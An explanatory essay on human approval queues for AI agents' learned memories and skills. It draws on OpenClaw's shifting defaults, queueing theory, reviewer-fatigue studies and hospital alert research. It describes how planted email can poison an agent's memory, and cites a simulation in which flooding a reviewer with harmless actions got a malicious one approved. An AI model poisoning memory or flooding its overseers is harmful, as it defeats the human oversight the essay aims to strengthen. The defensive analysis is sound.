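In May, the feature was still an experimental add-on. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* recommended that users start by requiring approval and see what kind of skills their agent proposed before letting it apply them automatically. It advised against automatic changes where an agent worked on untrusted input, often handled hostile web pages or email, or shared its skills with a broad team. In the June announcement of the full version, OpenClaw wrote that it "should show you the draft before it changes future runs". According to the manual from later that month, OpenClaw asked the user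 before an agent activated, rejected or quarantined a proposal.

By mid-July that prompt was off by default, though the agent still did not create proposals on its own unless the user allowed it. According to OpenClaw, when a user turned the prompt on, it showed the skill's name, a short description, the number of supporting files and the size of the text. Someone who relied on the prompt alone would have approved a skill without reading its instructions.

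OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes list the removal of these "redundant" prompts. The same release made automatic learning the default for new installations, while existing users kept their earlier choice. By September, the background review was editing learned skills with ordinary file tools. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings*, those edits bypassed the security scanner that proposals went through and left no snapshot to restore, so users needed their own backups. Repairs the agent made during a conversation were still scanned and still left a snapshot.

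In the September version of OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, the maintainers gave their reasons for this default under the heading "Why auto is safe to default". The file tools could work only in the folder of learned skills. The review ran separately from the user's work and had no more permissions than the conversation it came from. The agent was supposed to read the relevant files in full and check its changes. The maintainers acknowledged that an agent could still make an incorrect edit, and pointed people who wanted to review everything to the proposal mode.

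Most of these limit where the agent can write and what permissions it has. They would stop an agent that tried to alter other files, but the archive rule would have satisfied all of them because it belonged in the right folder and needed no special permission. The agent's own check of its work was the only protection on the list against a mistake that looked sensible.

The unofficial guide to OpenClaw warned that upgrading to the October beta would silently turn off background learning for anyone who had chosen to review it, and would set aside their pending proposals without installing them. Neither the guide nor the November manual gives a reason for ending proposals.

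Of the four routes, the default was blocking in June, close to saving freely in September, and notice and undo after that. September was the weak point because the default no longer included approval and background edits could not yet be undone. It is better to make undo work before loosening an approval requirement.

Users can still miss the notice that a background review has changed a skill. It appears as a line with an undo button in OpenClaw's own control panel, but many people talk to their agent through a messaging app. Notices there are off by default, and Slack never gets them. Unless users turn those on or open the panel, the agent saves changes without their knowledge. OpenClaw also doesn't announce the optional drafts, and once 50 are waiting, its reviews save nothing new.

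The shop owner's agent reads email from strangers all day. In May, OpenClaw advised against automatic changes in some situations, including this one. To review changes now, she would have to know that the draft mode exists and turn it on. Even then, the draft mode would cover only the background reviews, and the agent could still change a learned skill during a conversation, with the previous version saved.

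### What other products let users do

Hermes comes closest to a full gate when the user turns on its approval setting. Given the rates that Dash and colleagues found with the default settings, turning it on is worthwhile for an agent that reads a lot of outside material, though how many planted entries a person would then catch is unknown. New entries also don't load until the next session, but this short delay helps only if the user checks the memory before then.

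Since August 2026, a settings page has listed everything Anthropic's Claude remembers, and users can edit or delete any item, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Topics such as health and beliefs stay out of memory unless users choose to include them. Excluding them by default takes no reviewer's time, and it suits information whose exposure nobody could undo. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for teams and large organisations.

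With both Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, the owner has to decide to look at what has been saved. ChatGPT's saved memories can last longer than the chats they came from. A list of memories helps her catch facts she knows are wrong, such as her own old address. The accountant's supposed new address would look ordinary in that list unless the list also showed which email it came from.

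## Keeping the queue within the reviewers' time

Sorting entries by risk determines which changes should wait for a person, but that person may not have time to read them all. Suppose a company's agents send one reviewer 400 proposed changes a day, 4 of them bad, and she has 60 minutes to review them. If she reads every change, she has nine seconds for each.

Now suppose an automatic filter checks the changes first. It flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the harmless ones for her, and lets the rest take effect. On an average day she gets 3.6 bad changes and 39.6 harmless ones, about 43 in all, so she can spend about 83 seconds on each. About 8% of what she reads is bad, compared with 1% before. If she catches 80% of the bad changes that reach her, she stops about 2.9 of the 4. She misses 0.7, and the filter lets the other 0.4 through unread.

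The 80% is an assumption, so other values are worth trying. The last column gives the catch rate she would need, at nine seconds per change, to do equally well by reading everything.

| Catch rate on the filtered queue | Bad changes stopped, out of 4 | Break-even catch rate when reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 | 81% |
| 80% | 2.9 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 45% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 18% |

The break-even rate is always nine tenths of the filtered rate, because the filter sends the reviewer nine tenths of the bad changes. Reading everything is therefore better only if the reviewer loses less than a tenth of her catch rate when her time per change falls from 83 seconds to 9. That could be true of short facts that are obviously right or wrong. It is much less likely for a change like the shop owner's archive rule, where the reviewer has to imagine an invoice that hasn't arrived yet.

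In general, the number of bad items stopped is

*B* × (1 − *m*) × *c*,

where *B* is the number of bad items, *m* is the filter's miss rate, and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate at the load the filter leaves her. With *H* harmless items and a false positive rate of *f*, that load is *B*(1 − *m*) + *Hf* items. Loosening the filter lowers *m* but gives her more to read, which probably lowers *c*.

Suppose a looser filter flags 97% of the bad changes and 30% of the harmless ones. She then gets about 123 changes, has 29 seconds for each, and must catch 74% of the bad ones among them to do as well as before. A much stricter filter might flag 70% of the bad changes and 2% of the harmless ones. She would then get 11 changes and have more than five minutes for each, but even a perfect reviewer would stop only 2.8 bad changes because the filter would miss the other 1.2.

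An average of 83 seconds can also be misleading. If 10 of the 43 changes are skills that take five minutes each to read, they use up 50 minutes and leave 18 seconds for each of the others. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, examines this problem in patent offices, courts and scientific journals. For real review, Naito argues, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Naito suggests estimating the time from things a program can count, such as pages and references, and testing the estimates against recorded review times. For a memory queue, the program could count the words in an entry, the sources behind it and any scripts it contains.

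### Does less time mean worse review?

The best evidence on time per item comes from patents. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual American patent examiners through more than a million applications. Certain promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. Once these promotions had cut the hours roughly in half, examiners' grant rates had risen by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to prepare. Inventors who got these American patents succeeded less often when they applied in Europe and Japan, which suggests some of the extra approvals were mistakes.

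Easier cases probably don't explain the result, because the patent office assigns most applications to examiners at random within a field. The law also requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. Memory reviewers have no such rule, but they may behave as if they did, because explaining what is wrong with an entry takes more work than clicking "approve".

The effect of a long sitting is less clear. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,191 bowel scans that seven radiologists had read at two hospitals. Later tests confirmed growths in 12.3% of the patients whose scans a radiologist had read first that day, but only 7.6% of those whose scans came fifth or later. The odds of finding a growth fell by 7% with each successive scan. About nine in ten of the findings that doctors followed up were real, however late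 in the day the radiologist had made them, so the radiologists were missing growths rather than reporting more false ones. The drop could also have occurred because urgent scans were read first, although both hospitals normally read scans in date order.

Breast screening gives the opposite result. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* covers more than a million women and 360 expert readers. The share of cancers they found did not change as they read up to 200 cases without a break. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, close to the 1% of bad changes in the invented company's queue, so rarity alone does not make reviewers get worse during a sitting. Other breast-screening studies have mixed results. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* cites two in which reading in uninterrupted batches reduced unnecessary recalls without affecting detection,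 and a more recent one that found a fall in sensitivity.

Mammograms are uniform and a specialist can read one quickly, whereas these radiologists took about half an hour to read a bowel scan. Short facts may therefore tire a trained memory reviewer less than long skills do, but this is a guess. An owner can't use figures from either field to set a safe number of reviews per day.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

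Without measurements, some researchers assume a curve and calculate what would follow from it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves the actions of coding agents. The chance that this reviewer judges an item correctly is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of items reviewed so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 items, catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and catches 20% from the 65th onwards.

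Turan applied the equation to 125 deliberately difficult actions, having labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. A language model and some fixed rules gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer and the rest went ahead, so lowering the threshold sent the reviewer more actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when sending everything |
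|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row of the table, sending everything to the reviewer did worse than sending part of it. But Turan simulated the reviewer with an assumed fatigue curve that was not fitted to real people. A reviewer who tires this way is almost bound to do worse with too much to read, so the table is not evidence that real reviewers do. The percentages would not carry over to a memory queue either, since two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous.

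The result also depends on the order of the items. In this equation, adding an item to the end of the queue does not harm the review of earlier items. Sending everything does worse only because harmless actions use up the reviewer's early attention before some dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer took the actions from highest to lowest risk score, sending all of them would do at least as well as sending some, because even a tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five and nobody catches an action that skips review.

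Memories in quarantine can wait, so the reviewer can start with the riskiest, give each the time it needs, and stop when her hour is up. This works only if the risk scores are reasonably good and seeing a hundred more items in the queue doesn't make her rush the first ones.

A different curve would change the advice slightly. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who share a classification task with an AI system. Their accuracy rises as they warm up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls to 70%. On that curve, the riskiest item should come shortly after the start. Both shapes are modelling choices, and neither matches the flat line from breast screening.

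To fit a real curve, the owner of a queue would place seeded test items at random positions and record for each one:

- how many items the reviewer had already seen in that sitting, and how long ago she last took a break
- how long she spent on the item
- what kind of entry it was
- whether she caught it

The same reviewers would have to see test items both early and late in a sitting. Otherwise a difference between people could look like fatigue. This is a problem with the fall in catch rate among Anthropic's testers. If the true catch rate is about 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 test items for each part of the sitting, so a small office would need months or would have to pool its results with other offices.

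Attackers can exploit a tired reviewer by flooding the queue. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent most routine actions for review, the reviewer approved a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones 40% of the time.

### Why waits grow before the queue is full

The averages don't show how the invented reviewer falls behind on busy days. Reading 43 changes at 83 seconds each takes her whole hour, so if 50 arrive on Tuesday, she carries seven over to Wednesday. She can catch up only on a day when fewer than 43 arrive.

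*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the mathematics of waiting lines to people who check AI output. The average wait before a review starts is the product of three quantities: the average review time, a factor for how much review times vary, and *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the reviewers' time in use. The last quantity makes waits rise sharply as *u* approaches 1, when reviewers have so little free time that they are still working through one busy spell when the next begins.

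The table assumes that changes arrive at random, that reviews average 83 seconds, and that review times vary about as much as their average.

| Share of time in use | *u*/(1 − *u*) | Average wait, in minutes of reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 12.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 26 |
| 99% | 99 | 138 |

For somebody who reviews for an hour a day, 138 minutes spans more than two days, and each change also has to wait for the next session. To keep a fifth of her time free, the reviewer could take about 35 changes a day at 83 seconds each, or 43 at 67 seconds. A long skill delays the short entries behind it, so she could reserve a separate session for skills.

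Mistakes also create more work. If the reviewer later spends 20 minutes undoing a bad rule, she loses time she could have spent on 14 careful reviews. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI help cuts the average time a person spends on a task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few errors are missed and need long repairs. These repairs make the average wait longer than it was without AI, unless the team is already busy more than about three quarters of the time.

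Their model also predicts that reviewers will check less when the queue is long, even if they are neither tired nor bored. Each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer raises the level of risk at which she checks an item. In one example, risky drafts become more common, the queue slows down, and that level rises from 11% to 33%. This is theory with invented numbers, but it suggests that telling a reviewer to be more careful won't achieve much while she has a backlog.

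When changes arrive faster than she can review them, the backlog and the waiting time keep growing. If the company dropped the filter but she still took 83 seconds per change, she would finish 43 of the 400 each day. After five days, nearly 1,800 changes would be waiting, which would take her about 41 more days to review at that rate. Spending 83 seconds on every change would take more than nine hours a day.

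Adding reviewers can solve this if the number of proposals is stable, but it only delays the overload if that number keeps growing by a fixed percentage. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Patent offices and courts can't easily control how much people submit, but a company can make its own agents propose less.

### What to do with a full queue

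Naito proposes a fixed limit on reviewing hours, with unfinished items carried over to the next period. The limit protects the quality of review, because nobody has to hurry, but it doesn't stop the backlog from growing. The owner still has to decide what happens to changes that nobody reviews.

The system can reject a change that has waited too long, stop accepting new proposals while the queue is full, or approve a change that has waited too long. The table compares these policies for the company without its filter. It assumes the reviewer reads 43 changes a day in the order they arrive, catches 80% of the bad ones and never rejects a harmless one.

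| Policy | Bad changes that take effect per day | Harmless changes lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reject when too old | 0.1 | 353 |
| Stop new proposals | 0.1 | 353 |
| Approve when too old | 3.7 | 0 |

Approval by timeout makes the gate nearly useless when the reviewer is overloaded. It suits only the entries on the delay route. For entries that the gate blocks because of their risk, rejection is the better default. A rejected memory usually costs little, since the agent carries on as before and can propose it again. (The system should record such a change as expired, so that neither the agent nor the approval log treats it as a person's decision.)

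Corrections are an exception. If the shop owner's agent notices the unpaid invoice and proposes deleting the archive rule, but the proposal expires, the bad rule stays in force. When a correction expires, the system should therefore quarantine the old entry, or at least send the owner a separate warning.

A cap on the number of waiting proposals keeps the queue from growing, but it favours the proposals that arrived first. OpenClaw caps waiting drafts at 50, so 50 trivial suggestions could keep out an important one. A better rule would drop the least important waiting item to make room and tell the owner that the queue is full.

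All these policies ration the reviewer's time without adding to it. If hundreds of harmless changes expire every day, the gate is holding too many of them for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

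### Wikipedia's approval queue

Some editions of Wikipedia have for years used a similar approval system, called FlaggedRevs. Edits by new or anonymous contributors wait until a trusted volunteer approves them, and readers see the last approved version in the meantime. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared activity in 17 language editions during the year before and the year after each one adopted the system.

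The gate achieved its main purpose, as far fewer of the edits that volunteers later rejected became visible to readers. Tran and colleagues found some evidence that people without accounts contributed less, but no clear fall in contributions overall. Newcomers were slightly less likely to return. Among registered newcomers whose first edits were rejected, the return rate was 67% before the change and about 2% lower afterwards. The study could have missed moderate effects because the editions varied a lot.

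Contributors did not start submitting noticeably better edits, although some theorists had expected review to teach them. This may be partly because FlaggedRevs doesn't tell people whether volunteers accepted their edits. Review won't improve an agent's proposals either unless the system gives the agent the reviewers' decisions and the reasons for them.

Delays differed widely between Wikipedia editions. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with the right to review, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers, about an eighth as many, and a median wait of more than 13 days, over 150 times as long. Queueing theory allows for such a gap, but the two editions also differ in how many edits they receive and how active their reviewers are, so the number of reviewers can't explain all of it.

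When a Wikipedia edition switched the system on, the software also sent old edits by untrusted users to review. This created a backlog, and rejections jumped that month. Someone who adds a gate to an agent with a large existing memory should apply it to new entries first and work through the old ones separately. A gate can also work well for readers and still take more work than its operators want to do. Wikipedia's operators stopped allowing new editions to adopt the system in April 2017, citing technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain it.

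Unlike strangers whose edits are checked by volunteers, an agent can't get discouraged and leave, but its owner can lose patience with it. If she corrects the agent on Monday and the correction is still waiting for approval two weeks later, she will have to repeat it.

### An owner and a maximum age

A May 2026 post on the engineering blog tianpan.co describes an agent's task that had been sitting in an approval queue since the previous Tuesday by the time a customer complained. Nobody had been watching the queue. The post is opinion and offers no data, but it sensibly advises making one person responsible for clearing the queue and automatically passing an item to a deputy if that person doesn't act in time.

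It also recommends watching both the number of waiting items and the age of the oldest. Two items that have waited eight hours may mean the reviewer is on holiday, while forty items all under ten minutes old may just be a batch that arrived together. An alarm based only on the number of items would go off for the batch and miss the absent reviewer.

The maximum age should depend on when the change would be useful. The shop owner's inbox routine runs every Monday, so a proposed change to it needs a decision within a week, while she is also more likely to remember the Monday it came from. For a busier queue, its owner can turn the maximum age into a maximum length, because the average wait is roughly the number of waiting items divided by the number reviewers finish per day. If the company allows three days and its reviewer finishes 43 changes a day, the queue should hold no more than 129 changes.

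The shop owner has no deputy, so when she goes away for two weeks, her agent should stop proposing changes that need her approval. Otherwise she would come back to a queue she would be tempted to approve all at once. If the queue regularly passes its maximum age while she is at work, she should reduce what the agent sends her before she tries to read faster.

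## Removing items that need no human judgement

Fixed rules can take many items out of a queue before anyone reads them. A rule that stops the agent from proposing an entry, or discards the proposal, can at worst lose something useful, but a rule that lets entries take effect unread can allow a bad one to do harm before anyone has a chance to stop it. Nearly all the evidence on such rules comes from hospitals and from Google's checks on its own code, so applying it to agent memory is an inference.

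### Correcting the source

One source often accounts for much of a queue. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Orders that combined two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of all the alerts. The false alarms came from fixable faults in the software, which looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored facts about the patient such as heart measurements.

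St. Jude Children's Research Hospital adjusted its alerts to account for each patient's laboratory results. The People's Pharmacy reports that clinicians then saw 40% fewer interaction alerts. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* reports that the hospital had also suppressed some alerts outright, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the use of laboratory results.

The owner of a memory queue could do the same by grouping pointless and rejected proposals according to the process that wrote them. Suppose 120 of the 400 daily proposals in the invented company are notes such as "order 5512 is with the courier", which stop being true within two days. One line in the agent's saving instructions could prevent them all. This is the safest way to shorten the queue because it lets no bad entries through.

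The new line in the instructions might also stop the agent from noticing that one courier is always late. Such an omission is hard to spot, because nobody reviews an entry that the agent never proposes. To check, the owner could run the old and new instructions on the same week of conversations and read the entries that only the old instructions produced.

### Retiring checks that nobody acts on

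Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had 419 alerts that together appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff acted on 1.5% of those appearances. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes how 24 participants, many of them clinicians, reviewed some of these alerts in two rounds of about three months. Each participant was asked to look up how often an alert appeared and why it existed, read a random sample of cases, check the clinical evidence, and consult the people affected before changing anything.

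One team reviewed 84 alerts, switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. Alerts fell by about 71,000 a week, or 15%. More than half of that drop came from one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness, which had appeared about 40,800 times a week. Somebody cleaning up a memory gate should therefore start with the check that holds the most items.

McCoy and colleagues counted alerts but did not report whether removing them harmed patients. Their figure also overstates the number of interruptions prevented. Only 42,982 of the original weekly alerts interrupted anyone, so many of the 71,000 removed must have been notices that staff could ignore without clicking. Participants could win a prize for removing the most clicks but not for showing that an alert should stay, though they left more than a third of the alerts unchanged.

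A high override rate can identify a check worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the check is useless. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) describes a study that showed 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists at a Dutch hospital 24 interaction alerts, which made up 72% of the overridden interaction warnings there. No more than 13 of these 24 people agreed that the hospital could safely switch off any one alert. Some considered an alert unnecessary because they already knew about the interaction or routinely monitored for it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a colleague who doesn't know about the interaction, or a ward that doesn't monitor for it.

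The approval log alone is especially poor evidence of whether a check on memory items is still needed. If a reviewer approves everything, every check looks useless, and a rule that retires checks with few rejections would remove them just when she has stopped reading the items. Before a check is switched off, someone should carefully judge a sample of the items it has held.

### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

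Google applies a strict version of this policy to the automatic checks that warn its programmers of likely mistakes. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues list reasons developers ignore such warnings. The tool may be slow or separate from their normal work, the warning may not lead to any action, they may not trust the warning, or the bug may be possible in theory but never occur in practice.

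Google requires a new static analysis check to be easy to understand and act on, have the potential to improve the code significantly, and produce less than 10% "effective false positives", according to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*. These are warnings that developers see but don't act on, including those that identify a real fault but that developers don't understand. Developers can press a "Not useful" button, and the team behind the check reviews their feedback. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* explains that Google temporarily disables a tool if it exceeds the 10% limit.

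The policy puts the burden on whoever wrote the check, whereas hospitals usually leave it with whoever receives the alert. Sadowski and colleagues report that engineers at Google choose to fix thousands of the reported problems every day, so they seem to value the result. But a count of useful warnings doesn't measure how many bugs got through while a check was off. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper on work at Amazon, describes the share of warnings that lead to a code change as a good way to find poor rules, but says that true precision is infeasible to measure on industrial code because nobody knows which warnings are right.

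A memory gate could rarely meet Google's limit for serious risks, which applies to the share of warnings that are unhelpful, not to the false positive rate. In the office example, 99 of the 117 flags were wrong. To keep unhelpful flags to 10%, the gate could wrongly flag only 2 of the 1,980 harmless changes, about 0.1%. Google can accept missing some mistakes because colleagues review nearly all its code, but the gate may be the last check on a changed bank account in an agent's memory.

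The owner of a memory gate might apply the 10% limit to checks for untidy or trivial entries, and let reviewers suspend any check that exceeds it. Checks on payments, recipients and the gate's own settings should stay on even if most of what they hold is harmless, unless someone finds a more precise replacement.

### What hospitals found after switching alerts off

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of orders with alerts that clinicians cancelled rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

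The modest increase in acceptance may not mean that clinicians paid more attention. The hospital couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, so acceptance could have risen just because the less convincing alerts were gone. Clinicians did not pay more attention to other kinds of alert. Among orders with a single alert, they accepted the same share of duplicate-drug warnings as before and a slightly smaller share of allergy warnings.

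The counts are more worrying than the rates. Among orders with only an interaction alert, acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number of orders clinicians cancelled fell from 398 to 175. If clinicians responded to severe alerts as they had before, at least 220 orders that a warning would previously have stopped went through without one. Nobody checked how many of these were dangerous, and clinicians may have placed some of the earlier cancelled orders again. The researchers acknowledged that they might have removed important alerts.

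Few hospitals have looked for harm after cutting alerts. At St. Jude, two patient safety events followed from the changes during the study period. The People's Pharmacy points out that we don't know whether they harmed the patients, or how many such events would have happened anyway. *Optimization of drug–drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao, Ahumada and Desai, 2015) reports that another children's hospital had fewer alerts, fewer overrides and no serious safety events after it removed irrelevant interaction alerts. This is reassuring, but serious events are rare, and a hospital may not connect one with a warning that never appeared.

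The best evidence comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units, which switched in random order to software that gave alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. The researchers listed which combinations need an alert in intensive care and which don't (Medical Xpress, 2024). Among the trial's 9,887 patients, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations with the tailored alerts, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that doctors also monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid such a combination, and that stays in intensive care became shorter.

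This trial is good evidence for using a short list of alerts that experts have chosen for the setting. It is weaker evidence for switching alerts off, because only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, which added them in the other four. The main result also covers only combinations on the high-risk list, so it would not show harm from a combination that the experts had wrongly put on the other list.

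Few studies pay this much attention to outcomes. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a systematic review of studies in primary and long-term care, lists only five whose main outcome was patient harm.

### Sorting by severity

A gate that treats every item alike gives the reviewer no reason to read one more carefully than another. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared a year of records, covering 71,350 alerts, from two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One hospital varied the display of alerts by severity and made the most severe ones hard stops, which the doctor could not dismiss. The other displayed all alerts the same way.

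| Share of alerts that clinicians heeded | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure shows only that the hard stop worked as designed. The row for moderate alerts is more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and Paterno and colleagues measured whether doctors complied with the alerts, not whether complying was the right decision.

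The Boston hospital lost its alert tiers when it changed its software. For one pair of drugs, an antidepressant and a stomach medicine, the share of alerts that doctors heeded fell from 29.6% to 8.9%. The new software also showed far more alerts, and later in the ordering process, so the loss of tiers can't explain the whole fall. When the hospital later hid its least severe interaction alerts, the total number of interaction alerts halved, but doctors still heeded only 12.7% of the most severe ones, up from 9.1%. Once all alerts look the same, showing fewer of them may do little to restore doctors' attention.

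Each alert also has to be in the right severity tier. Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, asked a panel of experts to reconsider the 201 most frequent interaction alerts at one medical centre. After reading the evidence, the panel lowered the severity of 99. The clinicians in van der Sijs and colleagues' study could not agree on any alert to remove, but a panel that has to reach a decision may find it easier to lower an alert's severity than to remove it.

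For agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends automatic checks alone for minor wording changes, a colleague's review for new tools, and approval by several people for any increase in the agent's autonomy. This is a cloud vendor's advice, without measurements to support it. The lowest tier is limited to edits that can't materially change the agent's behaviour, but even a one-word edit can do so. Changing the shop owner's rule from "archive the supplier's receipts" to "archive the supplier's mail" could hide an invoice from her. This is another reason to sort entries by their possible effects, and the gate should show those about payments or recipients separately.

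### Duplicates and bundles

At one American teaching hospital in 2009 and 2010, 9.8% of medication warnings repeated an earlier one for the same patient, drug and prescriber. Merging these repeats would have saved little work there, but an agent that saves memories after every conversation may produce duplicates much more often.

A program can safely merge proposals that make the same change to the same entry. The merged item should list every source and be classified by the least trusted one, like any entry with mixed sources. Otherwise, merging the owner's remark about the accountant's address with a stranger's email could make the email look harmless. If the owner rejects the item, the program can automatically reject later copies until new evidence appears.

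Merging is risky when a program treats similar wording as identical. "Archive the supplier's receipts" and "archive the supplier's mail" differ by only one noun, but a program that merged them might show the reviewer only the safe one. Near-matches should stay separate, though the screen can show them side by side.

Combining different kinds of items into a single approval reduces the number of prompts but not the amount the reviewer has to read. Suppose the agent shows the shop owner "12 updates from this week" with one button to accept them all, and the archive rule is the ninth. She gets one prompt instead of 12, but she still has to examine 12 changes.

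Bayview's order system worked much like this. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, it put most of the alerts for one drug in the same window, in identical type, with one button to override them. Some orders produced 18 or more alerts. A doctor who wanted to dismiss a pointless duplicate warning also had to dismiss any allergy warning beside it. The new software in Boston let doctors override all the alerts for several orders with a single click. Neither hospital tested bundling by itself. Even so, if an agent's updates share a screen, each should have its own decision, and a risky update should never be part of a group.

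### Trusted sources and standing rules

An exemption lets entries from a particular source skip review. There is little evidence that this is safe, even when the source is an expert. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites researchers who suggested that hospitals tailor alerts to a doctor's experience, but who also warned that experts make mistakes when they are distracted or forget something. It also cites a study that found no sign that more experienced people differed in which prompts they accepted.

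Facts that the owner types herself are the natural exemption in a memory gate. She can still make a slip, but asking her to approve her own words a minute later is unlikely to catch it. Exempting an outside source is riskier. A thief may take over a supplier's mailbox after it has produced 300 harmless entries, and the thief's entries would then skip review. Past entries are also a poor guide once the agent's developer replaces the underlying model, because the old model produced them. An exemption should therefore cover one source and one kind of low-risk entry, and end when either the source or the model changes.

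In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules blocked fewer unrequested actions, even though most of their broad rules still required the agent to ask. Rules that stop the agent from asking can remove far more oversight, as Anthropic's figures on its coding agent show.

Almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The rules are often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% have rules that allow any command, and another 43% have rules that let programs such as Python run anything. That is almost everyone who wrote a rule if the percentages are of all users, or about half if they are of users with rules. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

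These users probably meant only to stop one annoying prompt. Letting the agent run Python for a test also lets it delete files, and the permission remains after the test ends. Anthropic's automatic mode now suspends the broadest permissions so that they can't bypass its safety check, but they apply again when the user leaves that mode.

In a memory gate, the equivalent would be "always save what you learn about suppliers", which covers both the packaging supplier's opening hours and its bank details. A safer rule is "until the end of March, save opening hours that I type myself". Before either rule takes effect, the program could show the owner which of the last hundred proposals the rule would have approved, including any she had rejected. If the archive rule appears in that list, she can see her new rule is too broad.

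### Sampling what the rules remove

A reviewer can let low-risk entries take effect and read only a random sample. Researchers sample overridden medical alerts in much the same way. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, experts judged only about 3% of the overrides. At the teaching hospital with the two blood thinners, pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. So about one reviewed override in 40 led to an accepted recommendation.

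Sampling saves a lot of time but stops very few bad entries. If a reviewer reads 5% of entries, the other 95% take effect unread, and she can only undo the bad ones she happens to find. Sampling therefore suits entries that can do little harm before someone corrects them. It is more useful for testing all the other methods of removing items from the queue.

Suppose a company's rules allow 3,000 proposals a month to take effect without human review. A careful reviewer checks a random 200 of them and finds 2 bad ones, which suggests about 30 a month. Because the reviewer found so few, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 107. The sample should include items from every rule, because one bad rule can go unnoticed among several good ones.

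Not all 30 are a loss, since the reviewer would have missed some of them anyway. The cut stops more bad changes than it lets through if

*K* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀) > *R* × *c*₀,

where *R* is the number of bad changes that the rules remove from the queue, *K* is the number that remain in it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the reviewer's catch rates before and after the cut. If she used to catch 40%, the company loses 12 catches a month. With 60 bad changes still in the queue, her catch rate would have to rise above 60% to make up for that. Bayview's experience suggests that such a rise is far from certain.

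This comparison treats all bad changes as equally harmful, but one tax return sent to a stranger does more harm than a dozen wrong opening hours, so the company should make the comparison separately for each tier. Ideally, the test starts two weeks before the cut. During those weeks, the rules only mark the items they would remove, and the reviewer still reads everything without seeing the marks. The company should also decide in advance how many bad items would justify reversing the cut, because people get used to a short queue and will be reluctant to give it up.

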